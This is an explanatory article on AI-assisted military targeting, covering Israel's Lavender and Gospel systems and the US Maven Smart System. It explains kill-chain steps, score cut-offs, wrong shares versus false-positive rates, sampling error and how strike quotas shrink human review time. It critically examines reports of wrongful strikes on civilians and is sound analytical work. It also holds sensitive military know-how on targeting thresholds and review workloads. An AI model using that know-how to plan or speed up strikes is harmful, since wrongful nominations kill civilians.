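# Error Rates, Human Review and Civilian Harm Limits in AI-Assisted Targeting

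## How a suggested target becomes a strike

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to suggest, rank or analyse the people, buildings and objects that an armed force might attack. Israel has used such software in Gaza, the United States has used it in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and both sides use it in the war in Ukraine. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main system had over 100,000 users by September 2026, about twice as many as in January. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran.

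Most of these programs are decision support systems, in which software makes suggestions and a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats the human decision as part of the definition of decision support. In practice, the distinction is less firm. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Also, a person who approves whatever the software proposes still formally makes the decision. How meaningful that decision is depends on the steps between the suggestion and the strike.

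### From data to weapon

Soldiers call those steps the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that AI mostly shortens the steps and does not replace them. The imaginary case below roughly follows the order in Noah Sylvia's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, with some finer distinctions from Wolf.

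Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a city. Before any software runs, commanders and lawyers decide which class of people they may attack, such as all active members of the group's armed wing. If they define that class too broadly, every later step will include the mistake, however well the software works. The army also collects data, including phone records, drone video, informants' reports and files from earlier wars. Nobody could sort it all by hand, so machine-learning models clean the raw data and pick out what looks relevant.

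A mechanic in the city repairs motorcycles, some of them for fighters. He shares a chat group with two of his customers and has changed phones twice this year. Another model, trained on records of known members of the armed group, compares his data with theirs and gives him a score of 83 out of 100. The score measures how closely his data resembles theirs and does not establish that he is a member. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) notes that facial recognition, which can feed such systems, likewise returns a probability, never a yes or no.

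Somebody has to choose a cut-off, the score above which the software puts a person on the list. With a cut-off of 80, the mechanic is nominated, which means he is proposed to the army for consideration as a target. With a cut-off of 90, he stays off the list, but so do some real fighters who score 85. No cut-off eliminates both wrongful nominations and missed fighters. Andersin describes the same trade-off in face matching, where a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

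A careful army tests the list of suggested targets before relying on it. Analysts draw a sample, check each suggested target by hand, and calculate the fraction that are not lawful targets, called the wrong share. Someone then decides whether the wrong share is low enough to use the list, and perhaps low enough to relax later checks. This decision is easy to overlook because it can be mistaken for a technical result.

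Next, an analyst opens the mechanic's file. With an afternoon to review it, she might listen to his calls and discover that he talks about carburettors, but in less than a minute she can confirm little beyond his name and sex. An explicit order may set her review time, or it may depend on how many analysts are on shift and how many targets their superiors want by morning. Wolf points out that if each operator takes longer over a nomination, the same staff will process fewer of them.

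After approving a name, the army still has to locate the man and establish that the person carrying a certain phone in a certain house that night is the mechanic and not his brother. Wolf separates classification (deciding whether someone belongs to the group) from identification (confirming that a particular person is the intended target). Traditional procedures usually required only one of the two for a given target, since soldiers made the judgment when they encountered someone in person. A system that nominates people from a database requires both, and a mistake in either can kill the wrong person.

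Planners then choose a weapon, a place and a time. They prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target, and a legal adviser comments on the plan. Many forces compare the forecast with a bystander limit, the number of expected civilian deaths above which the strike is barred or needs more senior approval. US documents called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. RUSI suspects that when there are thousands of strikes, legal advice may shrink to checking whether the forecast is within the limit. The forecast covers the people around the mechanic but not the chance that he was wrongly nominated, because planners treat him as a lawful target.

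A commander reviews the file and approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out. A strike is called "dynamic" if surveillance finds the target unexpectedly and the opportunity is brief. The planners then have less time for the estimate, and the rules of engagement are often looser.

After a strike, analysts should assess whether the weapon killed the intended person and who else died. This is probably the army's last chance to learn that it killed the wrong person. The findings should also go back into the models, or the software will repeat its errors. RUSI relays a claim that the Israeli army dropped these assessments for junior militants. An army that does so will keep quoting the error rate from its original sample.

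### The Gospel, Lavender and Maven

Three systems recur in the public record, and what armies confirm about them differs a good deal from what anonymous sources report.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other physical objects. The Israeli military confirms that it first used the system in an operation in 2021. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) says that the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research. According to this account, the analyst must then examine each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The army's spokesperson described the system less modestly in November 2023, saying that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the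 Hebrew outlet Local Call, quotes that statement. Its anonymous intelligence sources say that the system recommended strikes on the homes of suspected militants, and that the human check before each attack did not need to take long.

The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that inclusion in it does not make anyone a target. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described it very differently in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said that the software rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak suggested 37,000 people as targets. They also said that for some weeks the army acted on its output while knowing that about 10 percent of it was wrong. One officer said that each check beforehand took 20 seconds. A companion program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed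 man came home.

Outsiders cannot fully settle this dispute, and Wolf uses the report only as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate. The two accounts may differ partly because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say happened early in the war. But the accounts conflict on whether the military used AI to predict who is a militant. In a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described software that finds dangerous people by scoring their likeness to known militants and applying a cut-off, saying, "We rank the results and determine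 the threshold". The lecture does not show how officers used the software after October 2023.

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, fuses intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. According to a 2024 US government release summarised in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it helps soldiers identify and strike targets and helps move strikes through the chain of command for approval. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in aerial images. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent budget programme, DefenseScoop reported in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). A former senior defence official told the outlet that the new status could in theory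 lead to "doing targeting off of it", whereas until now the system had suggested targets for people to review.

Officials say much less about Maven's part in particular strikes. One exception is the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle near the raid that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. It is unclear what anyone established about the people inside before the helicopters fired.

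### Four legal rules and no numbers

International humanitarian law governs these decisions, and its most detailed text on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Four of the protocol's rules matter here.

- **Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52): attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.
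- **Presumption of civilian status** (Articles 50(1) and 52(3)): in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian, and a house, school or place of worship counts as being in civilian use.
- **Feasible precautions to verify** (Article 57(2)(a)(i)): those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a lawful one.
- **Proportionality** (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)): an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

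Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but both are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they must. Both accept distinction and proportionality as custom, and Israel's Supreme Court applied them as such in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Wolf considers the duty to verify "likely" customary too. The US version of that duty is narrower on paper, because the wording in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is "feasible precautions" rather than "all feasible precautions". Critics in Congress called the omission of "all" a dangerous lowering of the standard.

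The presumption of civilian status is the most disputed of the four. Until 2023 the US manual denied that customary law contained this presumption. The July 2023 revision reversed that position and told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts. Some lawyers still doubt that the Protocol's wording reflects custom, and others object to the word "presumption". The revised manual also lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. They may not attack on speculation, such as by targeting someone only because he is a man of military age. The IDF's published account requires precautions and a separate proportionality assessment for every strike, but it contains no rule for cases of doubt.

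None of the four rules gives a number. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt protects the mechanic, how many minutes of checking are feasible, or how many of his neighbours would be too many. The US manual expressly sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". A military lawyer writing in the *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argued that this is unworkable because doubt is almost always present in targeting, and an adviser who invokes the presumption cannot tell the commander what degree of certainty would overcome it. There are good reasons for leaving the law open, since a tank in a desert and a flat in a crowded city call for different care. But software needs a cut-off in place of words like "feasible" and "excessive", and acting on a list of thousands of names requires a staffing plan and usually a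 limit on harm to bystanders.

Armies therefore set the figures themselves, and different people may set them at different times. An engineer may have reasonable grounds for the cut-off, a colonel for the sample test and a general for the bystander limit. Together, their choices turn a measured error rate into a number of civilians the force should expect to kill in every hundred strikes. It is quite possible that the organisation accepts this level of harm without anyone having calculated it, let alone approved it.

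## What a stated error rate measures

Officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had a 10 percent error rate. That could mean a few thousand people or a few hundred thousand, depending on what it is 10 percent of. Armies, journalists and lawyers use "error rate" for several fractions, often without saying which.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Software that decides whether to nominate someone can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can nominate a real fighter or leave a civilian off the list. It can also nominate a civilian, which statisticians call a false positive, or leave off a real fighter, which they call a false negative. Three fractions describe the mistakes:

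- **Wrong share:** wrongful nominations ÷ all nominations.
- **False-positive rate:** wrongful nominations ÷ everyone who is not a lawful target, nominated or not.
- **Miss rate:** real targets left off the list ÷ all real targets.

The wrong share and the false-positive rate have the same numerator but very different denominators. In an invented example, a territory has 2.2 million residents, 35,000 of whom belong to an armed group, and a program nominates 37,000 people. The 37,000 matches the reported peak of Lavender's list. The 35,000 is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not an estimate of Hamas's strength.

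With a wrong share of 10 percent, 3,700 people on the list do not belong to the group. The other 33,300 do, so the program has missed 1,700 of the group's 35,000 members, a miss rate of about 5 percent. The territory has 2,165,000 non-members, so the false-positive rate is only 0.17 percent. If the 10 percent were a false-positive rate, the program would have nominated about 216,500 non-members, far more than the 37,000 names on the list. Lavender's reported figure must therefore be a wrong share.

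Some commentary interprets the figure correctly. A post from the Lieber Institute takes the 10 percent to mean thousands of civilians, which is consistent with 10 percent of nominations being wrong. Wolf first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a method classifies non-targets as targets, but then uses the phrase for one wrong name in every 100 nominated. This inconsistency doesn't undermine Wolf's legal argument, but a reader who applied the definition to Lavender's 10 percent would overstate the number of wrongful nominations in the example nearly sixtyfold.

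"Accuracy" is just as easy to misread. In statistics it usually means the fraction of all decisions that were right, including decisions not to nominate someone. In the example, a program that nominated nobody would be 98.4 percent accurate, because 98.4 percent of the residents are not members. When the officers called Lavender 90 percent accurate, they evidently meant that 90 percent of the people it nominated were members.

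The wrong share also depends on something outside the software, the base rate, which is the fraction of the screened population who really are lawful targets. If b is the base rate, f the false-positive rate and m the miss rate, then

wrong share = (1 − b) × f ÷ [(1 − b) × f + b × (1 − m)]

In the example, b is about 1.6 percent. If an army uses the same program, with the same f and m, in a territory of the same size that has only 10,000 members, the program still nominates about 3,700 civilians, because the number of civilians is roughly the same. But it finds only about 9,500 members, so the wrong share of the list rises from 10 to 28 percent. An army that takes a well-tested program to a new area, or keeps using it after the armed group has shrunk, can therefore get a much worse list even though the software hasn't changed.

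### What happens when the cut-off moves

The motorcycle mechanic, with a score of 83, was on the list when the cut-off was 80 but not when it was 90. The table extends the invented example to three cut-offs. Only the middle row uses the numbers above. The numbers in the other two rows were chosen to show a plausible pattern.

| Cut-off | Nominated | Members | Non-members | Wrong share | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
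|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 46% |
| 80 | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 10% | 0.17% | 5% |
| 70 | 60,000 | 34,500 | 25,500 | 42.5% | 1.2% | 1% |

Lowering the cut-off adds names and removes none, so the miss rate falls or stays the same, and the false-positive rate rises or stays the same. The wrong share could fall, but it will rise as long as people with higher scores are more likely to be members, which must be true for the scores to be useful.

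The last step, lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70, adds 23,000 people, of whom 1,200 are members and 21,800 are not. About 95 percent of these additions are wrong, compared with 42.5 percent of the whole list at 70. An officer who tested the list at 80 and still quoted "10 percent" at 70 would understate the error rate by a factor of about four.

A targeting program can also fail militarily by missing fighters. Wolf imagines a program that nominates only people who show every suspicious feature. Its nominations might be right 99 times in 100 and it might still miss half of the fighters, because fighters vary and some never change their phones.

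A score is calibrated if it is a reliable probability, so that, for instance, 83 of every 100 people who score 83 are members. Planners could then add up the scores of everyone above a cut-off to estimate what share of them are not members. The NZ Herald describes Lavender's output as a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to be a militant, and +972's sources describe the rating in similar terms. But the Unit 8200 lecture described a ranking by likeness, which can put people in the right order even if its numbers are not probabilities. With a ranking like that, planners would still need a hand-checked sample to estimate the error rate.

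### Where Lavender's 10 percent came from

According to +972's sources, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They concluded that Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. From then on, the sources said, officers were in effect to treat a nomination as an order, with no requirement to ask why the software had made it or to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

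Sampling from the people Lavender nominated is the correct way to measure what share of them were nominated wrongly, and sampling at random is better than what many organisations do. Such a sample cannot measure the miss rate, because that would require checking people Lavender left off.

Almost all public information about this test comes from a few interviews. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information on Lavender comes primarily from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israeli outlet Ynetnews also describes the random sampling, the 90 percent result and the approval, but it appears to draw on the same officers, so it adds little corroboration.

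The Israeli military says that an analyst must examine every suggestion independently. It also told +972 that no kill list of the kind described exists, but it did not offer an alternative to the error rate the officers gave.

This disagreement affects whether the 10 percent would be a share of nominations or of approved strikes. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* relays a defence of the army by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call such tools a very preliminary part of the process. They argue that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the suggestions and sometimes send them back. If that happened routinely, the share of errors would have been lower among approved strikes than among nominations. If, as the officers said, the only check was whether the target was a man, the two shares would have been nearly equal.

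The officers also said the list kept changing after the test. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days when they ran out of people with high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets. B. said the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly at times, and the software then began listing police officers and civil defence workers.

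Lowering the cut-off and widening the definition both lengthen the list, but they affect a stated error rate differently. A lower cut-off adds people who resemble militants less, so a fair new sample would show a higher error rate. A wider definition changes what counts as an error. If the army decides that police officers are operatives, a police officer on the list no longer counts as an error, and the measured rate can fall while the list gets worse. The officers who describe the sample mention only one, and they do not say that anyone repeated it when the cut-off or the definition changed. If nobody did, the 10 percent applies to the list as it stood about two weeks into the war, and nobody measured the error rate of later lists.

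### How much a few hundred checks can establish

Suppose that the staff checked 300 people and found 30 wrong. Another random 300 from the same list would probably have given a slightly different number. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 of 100 such samples, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the fraction found wrong and n the number checked. With p at 0.10 and n at 300, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the true wrong share plausibly lies between 6.6 and 13.4 percent. On a list of 37,000, that is between about 2,400 and 5,000 people.

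"Several hundred" could also mean 800, in which case the range narrows to between 7.9 and 12.1 percent, or roughly 2,900 to 4,500 people. To cut the margin to one percentage point, the staff would have had to check about 3,500 files, which is a lot of work in the second week of a war but less than a tenth of the list.

A range of 2,400 to 5,000 is wide in human terms, but it probably would not have changed the decision, since an army prepared to accept 10 percent would presumably accept 13. Small samples are more misleading about parts of the list. If 30 of the 300 people had scored just above the cut-off and three of them were wrongly listed, the measured share of wrong names in that group would again be 10 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. The sample would therefore provide very little information about the names near the cut-off, which are the most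 likely to be wrong and the ones an officer needs to know about before lowering it further.

All these ranges cover only the luck of the draw. They assume that the checkers were always right.

### What the 10 percent leaves out

The checkers needed some standard of truth to compare Lavender's nominations with. +972's sources say they checked the sample manually, but do not explain what evidence they used or how they treated doubtful cases. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they could easily have made the same mistakes. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they never rejected a real member but recognised only two of every three non-members. If they judged 10 percent of the nominations wrong, the true share would be 15 percent, or 5,550 people on a list of 37,000. Checking more files in the same way would not correct this.

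The checkers also had to judge each nomination by the right legal standard. As +972 reports it, the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", while B. described the remaining 10 percent as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, civil defence workers and ministry staff. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is ordinarily a civilian. If the checkers had counted such people as correct, more than 10 percent of the people nominated would not have been lawful targets. One source complained that the boundary was vague, asking whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong and has left, is an operative.

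The same looseness reportedly affected the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He also worried that software trained on the phone habits of civil defence workers would look for people with similar habits across the whole population, and that most of the people it found would be civilians. Elliott makes a related point with a deliberately crude model that looks for men of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a model could be right about sex, age and connection nearly every time, and an analyst would still learn very little from it about whether attacking the man is permitted.

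Wolf explains that the gap is hard to close because a person becomes a lawful target through something he does or belongs to, such as transporting munitions for an armed group, and software rarely observes that directly. It relies instead on proxies, which are features that tend to accompany membership. A soldier's uniform is an excellent proxy, but chat groups and changes of phone or address are weak ones that become useful only in combination. As an example of how proxies can fail, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes SKYNET, an American program that searched phone metadata from Pakistan for terrorism suspects and identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda. He had been travelling regularly to places with known terrorist activity because he was reporting on them.

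A correct nomination can also lead the army to strike the wrong person. B. said that Hamas members commonly gave their phones to a son, an older brother or a random man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. He said that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. It is unclear whether the hand-checked sample would have caught them, because a checker reading the file could correctly confirm that the named man belonged to Hamas while somebody else was carrying his phone. If 10 percent of nominations were wrong and the phone had changed hands in 5 percent of the remaining cases, 14.5 percent of targets would be wrong at the time of the strike.

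War makes this worse over time. One of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, lose them, or hand them to a friend or a wife. The commander of Unit 8200 wrote a book recommending features to use as signs of militancy, including frequent changes of phone and address. These changes may be fairly unusual in peacetime, but civilians make them too after hundreds of thousands of people have fled their homes. A model trained on pre-war data will then give many civilians higher scores than before.

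Finally, an average can hide large differences in risk between groups. The sources said Lavender tended to flag certain people by mistake, including police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative. Suppose that 6,000 of the 37,000 nominations came from such groups and that 46 percent of those were wrong, against 3 percent of the rest. Overall, 10 percent of nominations would still be wrong. Wolf describes a similar danger with ethnicity. If most of the targets in the training data come from one ethnic group and most of the civilians from another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of membership and make more mistakes wherever the civilians belong to the first group.

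None of this proves that people working by hand would have produced a better list. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must nominate more civilians than people do. Their argument is fair, and armies seldom measure the error rate of lists that officers compile themselves. But to settle it, someone would have to check a sample of handmade nominations against the same definition and evidence, and the officers mention no such comparison.

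### Test results for image recognition

Maven's recognition models identify objects in pictures and video, while Lavender predicts who belongs to an armed group. Maven's models are easier to test because a tester can often establish the truth by looking at the picture or by placing a real tank in a field for the test. The published results still vary greatly, partly because test conditions differed and partly because the testers counted different things.

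The earliest figures, now dated, come from Project Maven. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, relayed a report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, gives a much bleaker account of the first deployment, in Somalia. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

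The two figures could both be true. If a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, yet 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 percent, are wrong. Manson's account of those first models suggests something like this. In an interview in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she said that they were "picking up everything". The models also processed each frame of video separately, so an object's marker flickered on and off as they detected it in one frame and missed it in the next. Testers would therefore report different error rates for the same footage depending on whether they counted frames or vehicles.

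Toh and Ayoub cite later figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's models correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time. These rates cover only real tanks, so they imply miss rates of about 40, 70 and 16 percent. They do not measure how often the software labelled a tractor or a school bus as a tank, which matters most to civilians. A model that labels an object a tank only at high confidence could miss most tanks and almost never mislabel anything else as one.

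A 2021 Air Force test, also in Toh and Ayoub, shows how much a result depends on the test footage. A target recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time because the testers used images taken from a different angle than its training images. Manson described a similar weakness in models trained to recognise Chinese ships, which could lose track of a vessel when sea spray got on the camera lens of a small drone boat.

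These figures are poor evidence about the models in use in late 2026. Image recognition has improved a great deal, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the performance of the wider Maven platform has risen dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) calls computer vision a mature technology whose remaining problem is adoption. It is referring to spotting changes across a wide area and following objects such as vehicles and launchers over time. The claim is plausible for those uses, since a false alarm may take only a few minutes of an analyst's time, but reliably following a truck does not establish whether its driver is a lawful target.

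Officials have recently said more about speed than about error. When The Cipher Brief asked the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, how the work was progressing in 2025, he said that the best measure was how quickly the models ran and that latency had improved by 80 percent in a year. He added that the task is hard because an object of interest may fill about two hundredths of one percent of a satellite image. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy". CSIS reports an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army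 exercise. They rightly object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, since a faster tool may make more or fewer mistakes than a person.

The NGA has begun to standardise tests of computer vision models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes a pilot meant to set a government standard for how robust and reliable these models are. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day validation process. The value of an accreditation to a commander will depend on whether the test included snow, odd camera angles and civilian vehicles, and on whether the testers reported false detections separately from misses.

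Even a complete test report would not settle how much error is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have never agreed on risk thresholds for AI like those engineers use for nuclear plants. They also reject average human performance as the standard because, they say, AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That objection seems too strong for a tank recogniser, where the soldiers' 84 percent is useful to know. It is stronger when the software makes different kinds of mistakes from people, since someone who is good at catching human errors may be bad at catching the software's. Military officials told Manson they would tolerate more error at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. In both places, Maven's detections appear as yellow boxes on a screen, and a person has to decide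 whether to accept them.

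## What human reviewers can catch in the time they have

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on how much time she has and what she checks. In the best-known case, +972 Magazine's sources said officers checked only that the target was a man before the army bombed the home of an alleged junior militant on Lavender's list. B., a senior officer, said he spent 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day, because it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

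### The 20-second check in Gaza

Officers assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Listening for a man's voice could therefore reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife. If he had given it to his brother, the officer would hear a man and approve the nomination. A policeman, a militant's cousin or a man who shared a fighter's name would also pass. Somebody still had to assess the expected harm to bystanders before the bombing, but that assessment would not have caught the misidentification.

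Senior commanders got more attention. One source said "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only militants the army bombed at home. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of a commander's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing eligible for such strikes, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

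The sources disagree about how long officers used the 20-second check, so it is impossible to say how many strikes followed one. B. said officers did fuller checks at first and dropped them as they came to trust the software. Others dated the army's sweeping approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source said officers put everyone on the list into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

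A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes much more variation. Vetting a nomination from Lavender or the Gospel could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work".

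*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same investigation in a footnote to argue that early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. The investigation only partly supports this claim. It shows that many checks took longer, but it also confirms that some officers checked only the target's sex. The 20 seconds are best understood as one officer's practice for one class of target during one stage of the war.

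Even that should not have happened under the Israeli military's rules. The IDF requires an analyst to examine each target independently and an intelligence officer to approve it, so a listing in Lavender is never enough on its own. A military spokesman said publicly in April 2024 that every target also needs a field commander's approval (UPI, 2024).

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on The New York Times's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The IDF (2025) responded that only three of the officers had described units where being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant. It said it was "currently unaware" of such cases, which would breach its protocols, and suggested that the three might not have known about later checks by commanders.

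The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the published rules set no minimum review time or number of sources. An analyst who listens to one phone call has, in a very weak sense, examined the target independently, and an intelligence officer and a commander can both sign within a minute. The military has also admitted that in certain phases officers lacked the time or resources for some measures to estimate civilian casualties, and said that omitting them was lawful because they were not feasible. It has made no such admission about establishing who the target was.

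The accounts conflict on whether anyone authorised the short check. B. described it as the protocol, but the military says its rules forbid it. Records of how long analysts had each file open and how many files they rejected could settle much of the disagreement, but the military's account includes neither figure.

### How a quota sets the review time

Lavender's list had 37,000 names at its peak. The table shows how much work it would take to check them all. The last column assumes 100 reviewers, a number chosen for illustration, who each spend eight hours a day on checks.

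| Time per nomination | Total work | Time for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | about 8 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | about 13 weeks |

The assumption of 100 is plausible. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli targeting centre around the clock early in the war, and that many of the analysts had to vet nominations.

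Reviewers seldom choose their own pace. Commanders decide how many people do the checking and how many targets they want each day, and the average review time follows from that:

time per nomination = reviewers × hours each works per day ÷ nominations checked per day

If the 100 reviewers must deliver 400 approved targets a day and they approve everything, they have two hours for each. If their superiors double the quota without adding staff, they have one hour. If they reject one nomination in five at the original quota, they must check 500 to deliver 400, which leaves 96 minutes for each. Because every rejection reduces the time they have per target, reviewers have an incentive to overlook the mistakes they are supposed to find.

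Adding names is also much quicker than checking them. One of +972's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he put about 1,200 new targets into the tracking system on his own initiative. Checking each of those names for ten minutes would have taken about 200 hours.

Workload doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks. Three dozen of them take 12 minutes, and at ten minutes each they would take six hours, which fits into a working day. B. presumably had other duties, and he said the short check saved a lot of time. But the source who thought junior militants were not worth the manpower gave a reason that would apply even if the army had analysts to spare.

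According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day. At that overall pace, the 100 imaginary reviewers would have two and a half hours for each target. Here too, longer checks were probably possible for many targets, unless far fewer people did the checking or other work took up most of their shifts.

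Dividing the length of a day by the number of targets struck often understates the time available to review each one. An air force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day would have only 86 seconds per target if one person did all the reviews, without sleeping, and started on the day of the strikes. A team of 100 reviewers could give each target 48 minutes in a single eight-hour working day, and they might have done much of the work months earlier.

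Armies prepare many targets in advance. Israel's intelligence corps had long kept a target bank, for which analysts confirmed each finding with at least two independent sources and kept it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer validated each entry. The former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the Gospel then produced 100 a day. Strikes on banked targets and on targets the software suggested that morning count the same in a daily total, although the targets went through very different reviews.

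A single strike can rely on both old and new information, as the opening of the 2026 war on Iran shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US and Israeli officers had built the attack on Iran's leaders into the war plan during extensive consultations. They changed the timing at the last minute, after Israel learned that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. The target had therefore been chosen in advance, but the intelligence about who would be there was new. A carefully prepared target file can still become wrong, and relying on an old file can be as dangerous as a hurried check. This is one of the issues in the Minab school strike.

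Elliott used the pace of strikes to question Israel's legal reviews. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target. He found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that speed, though he accepted that the army had probably validated some before the war.

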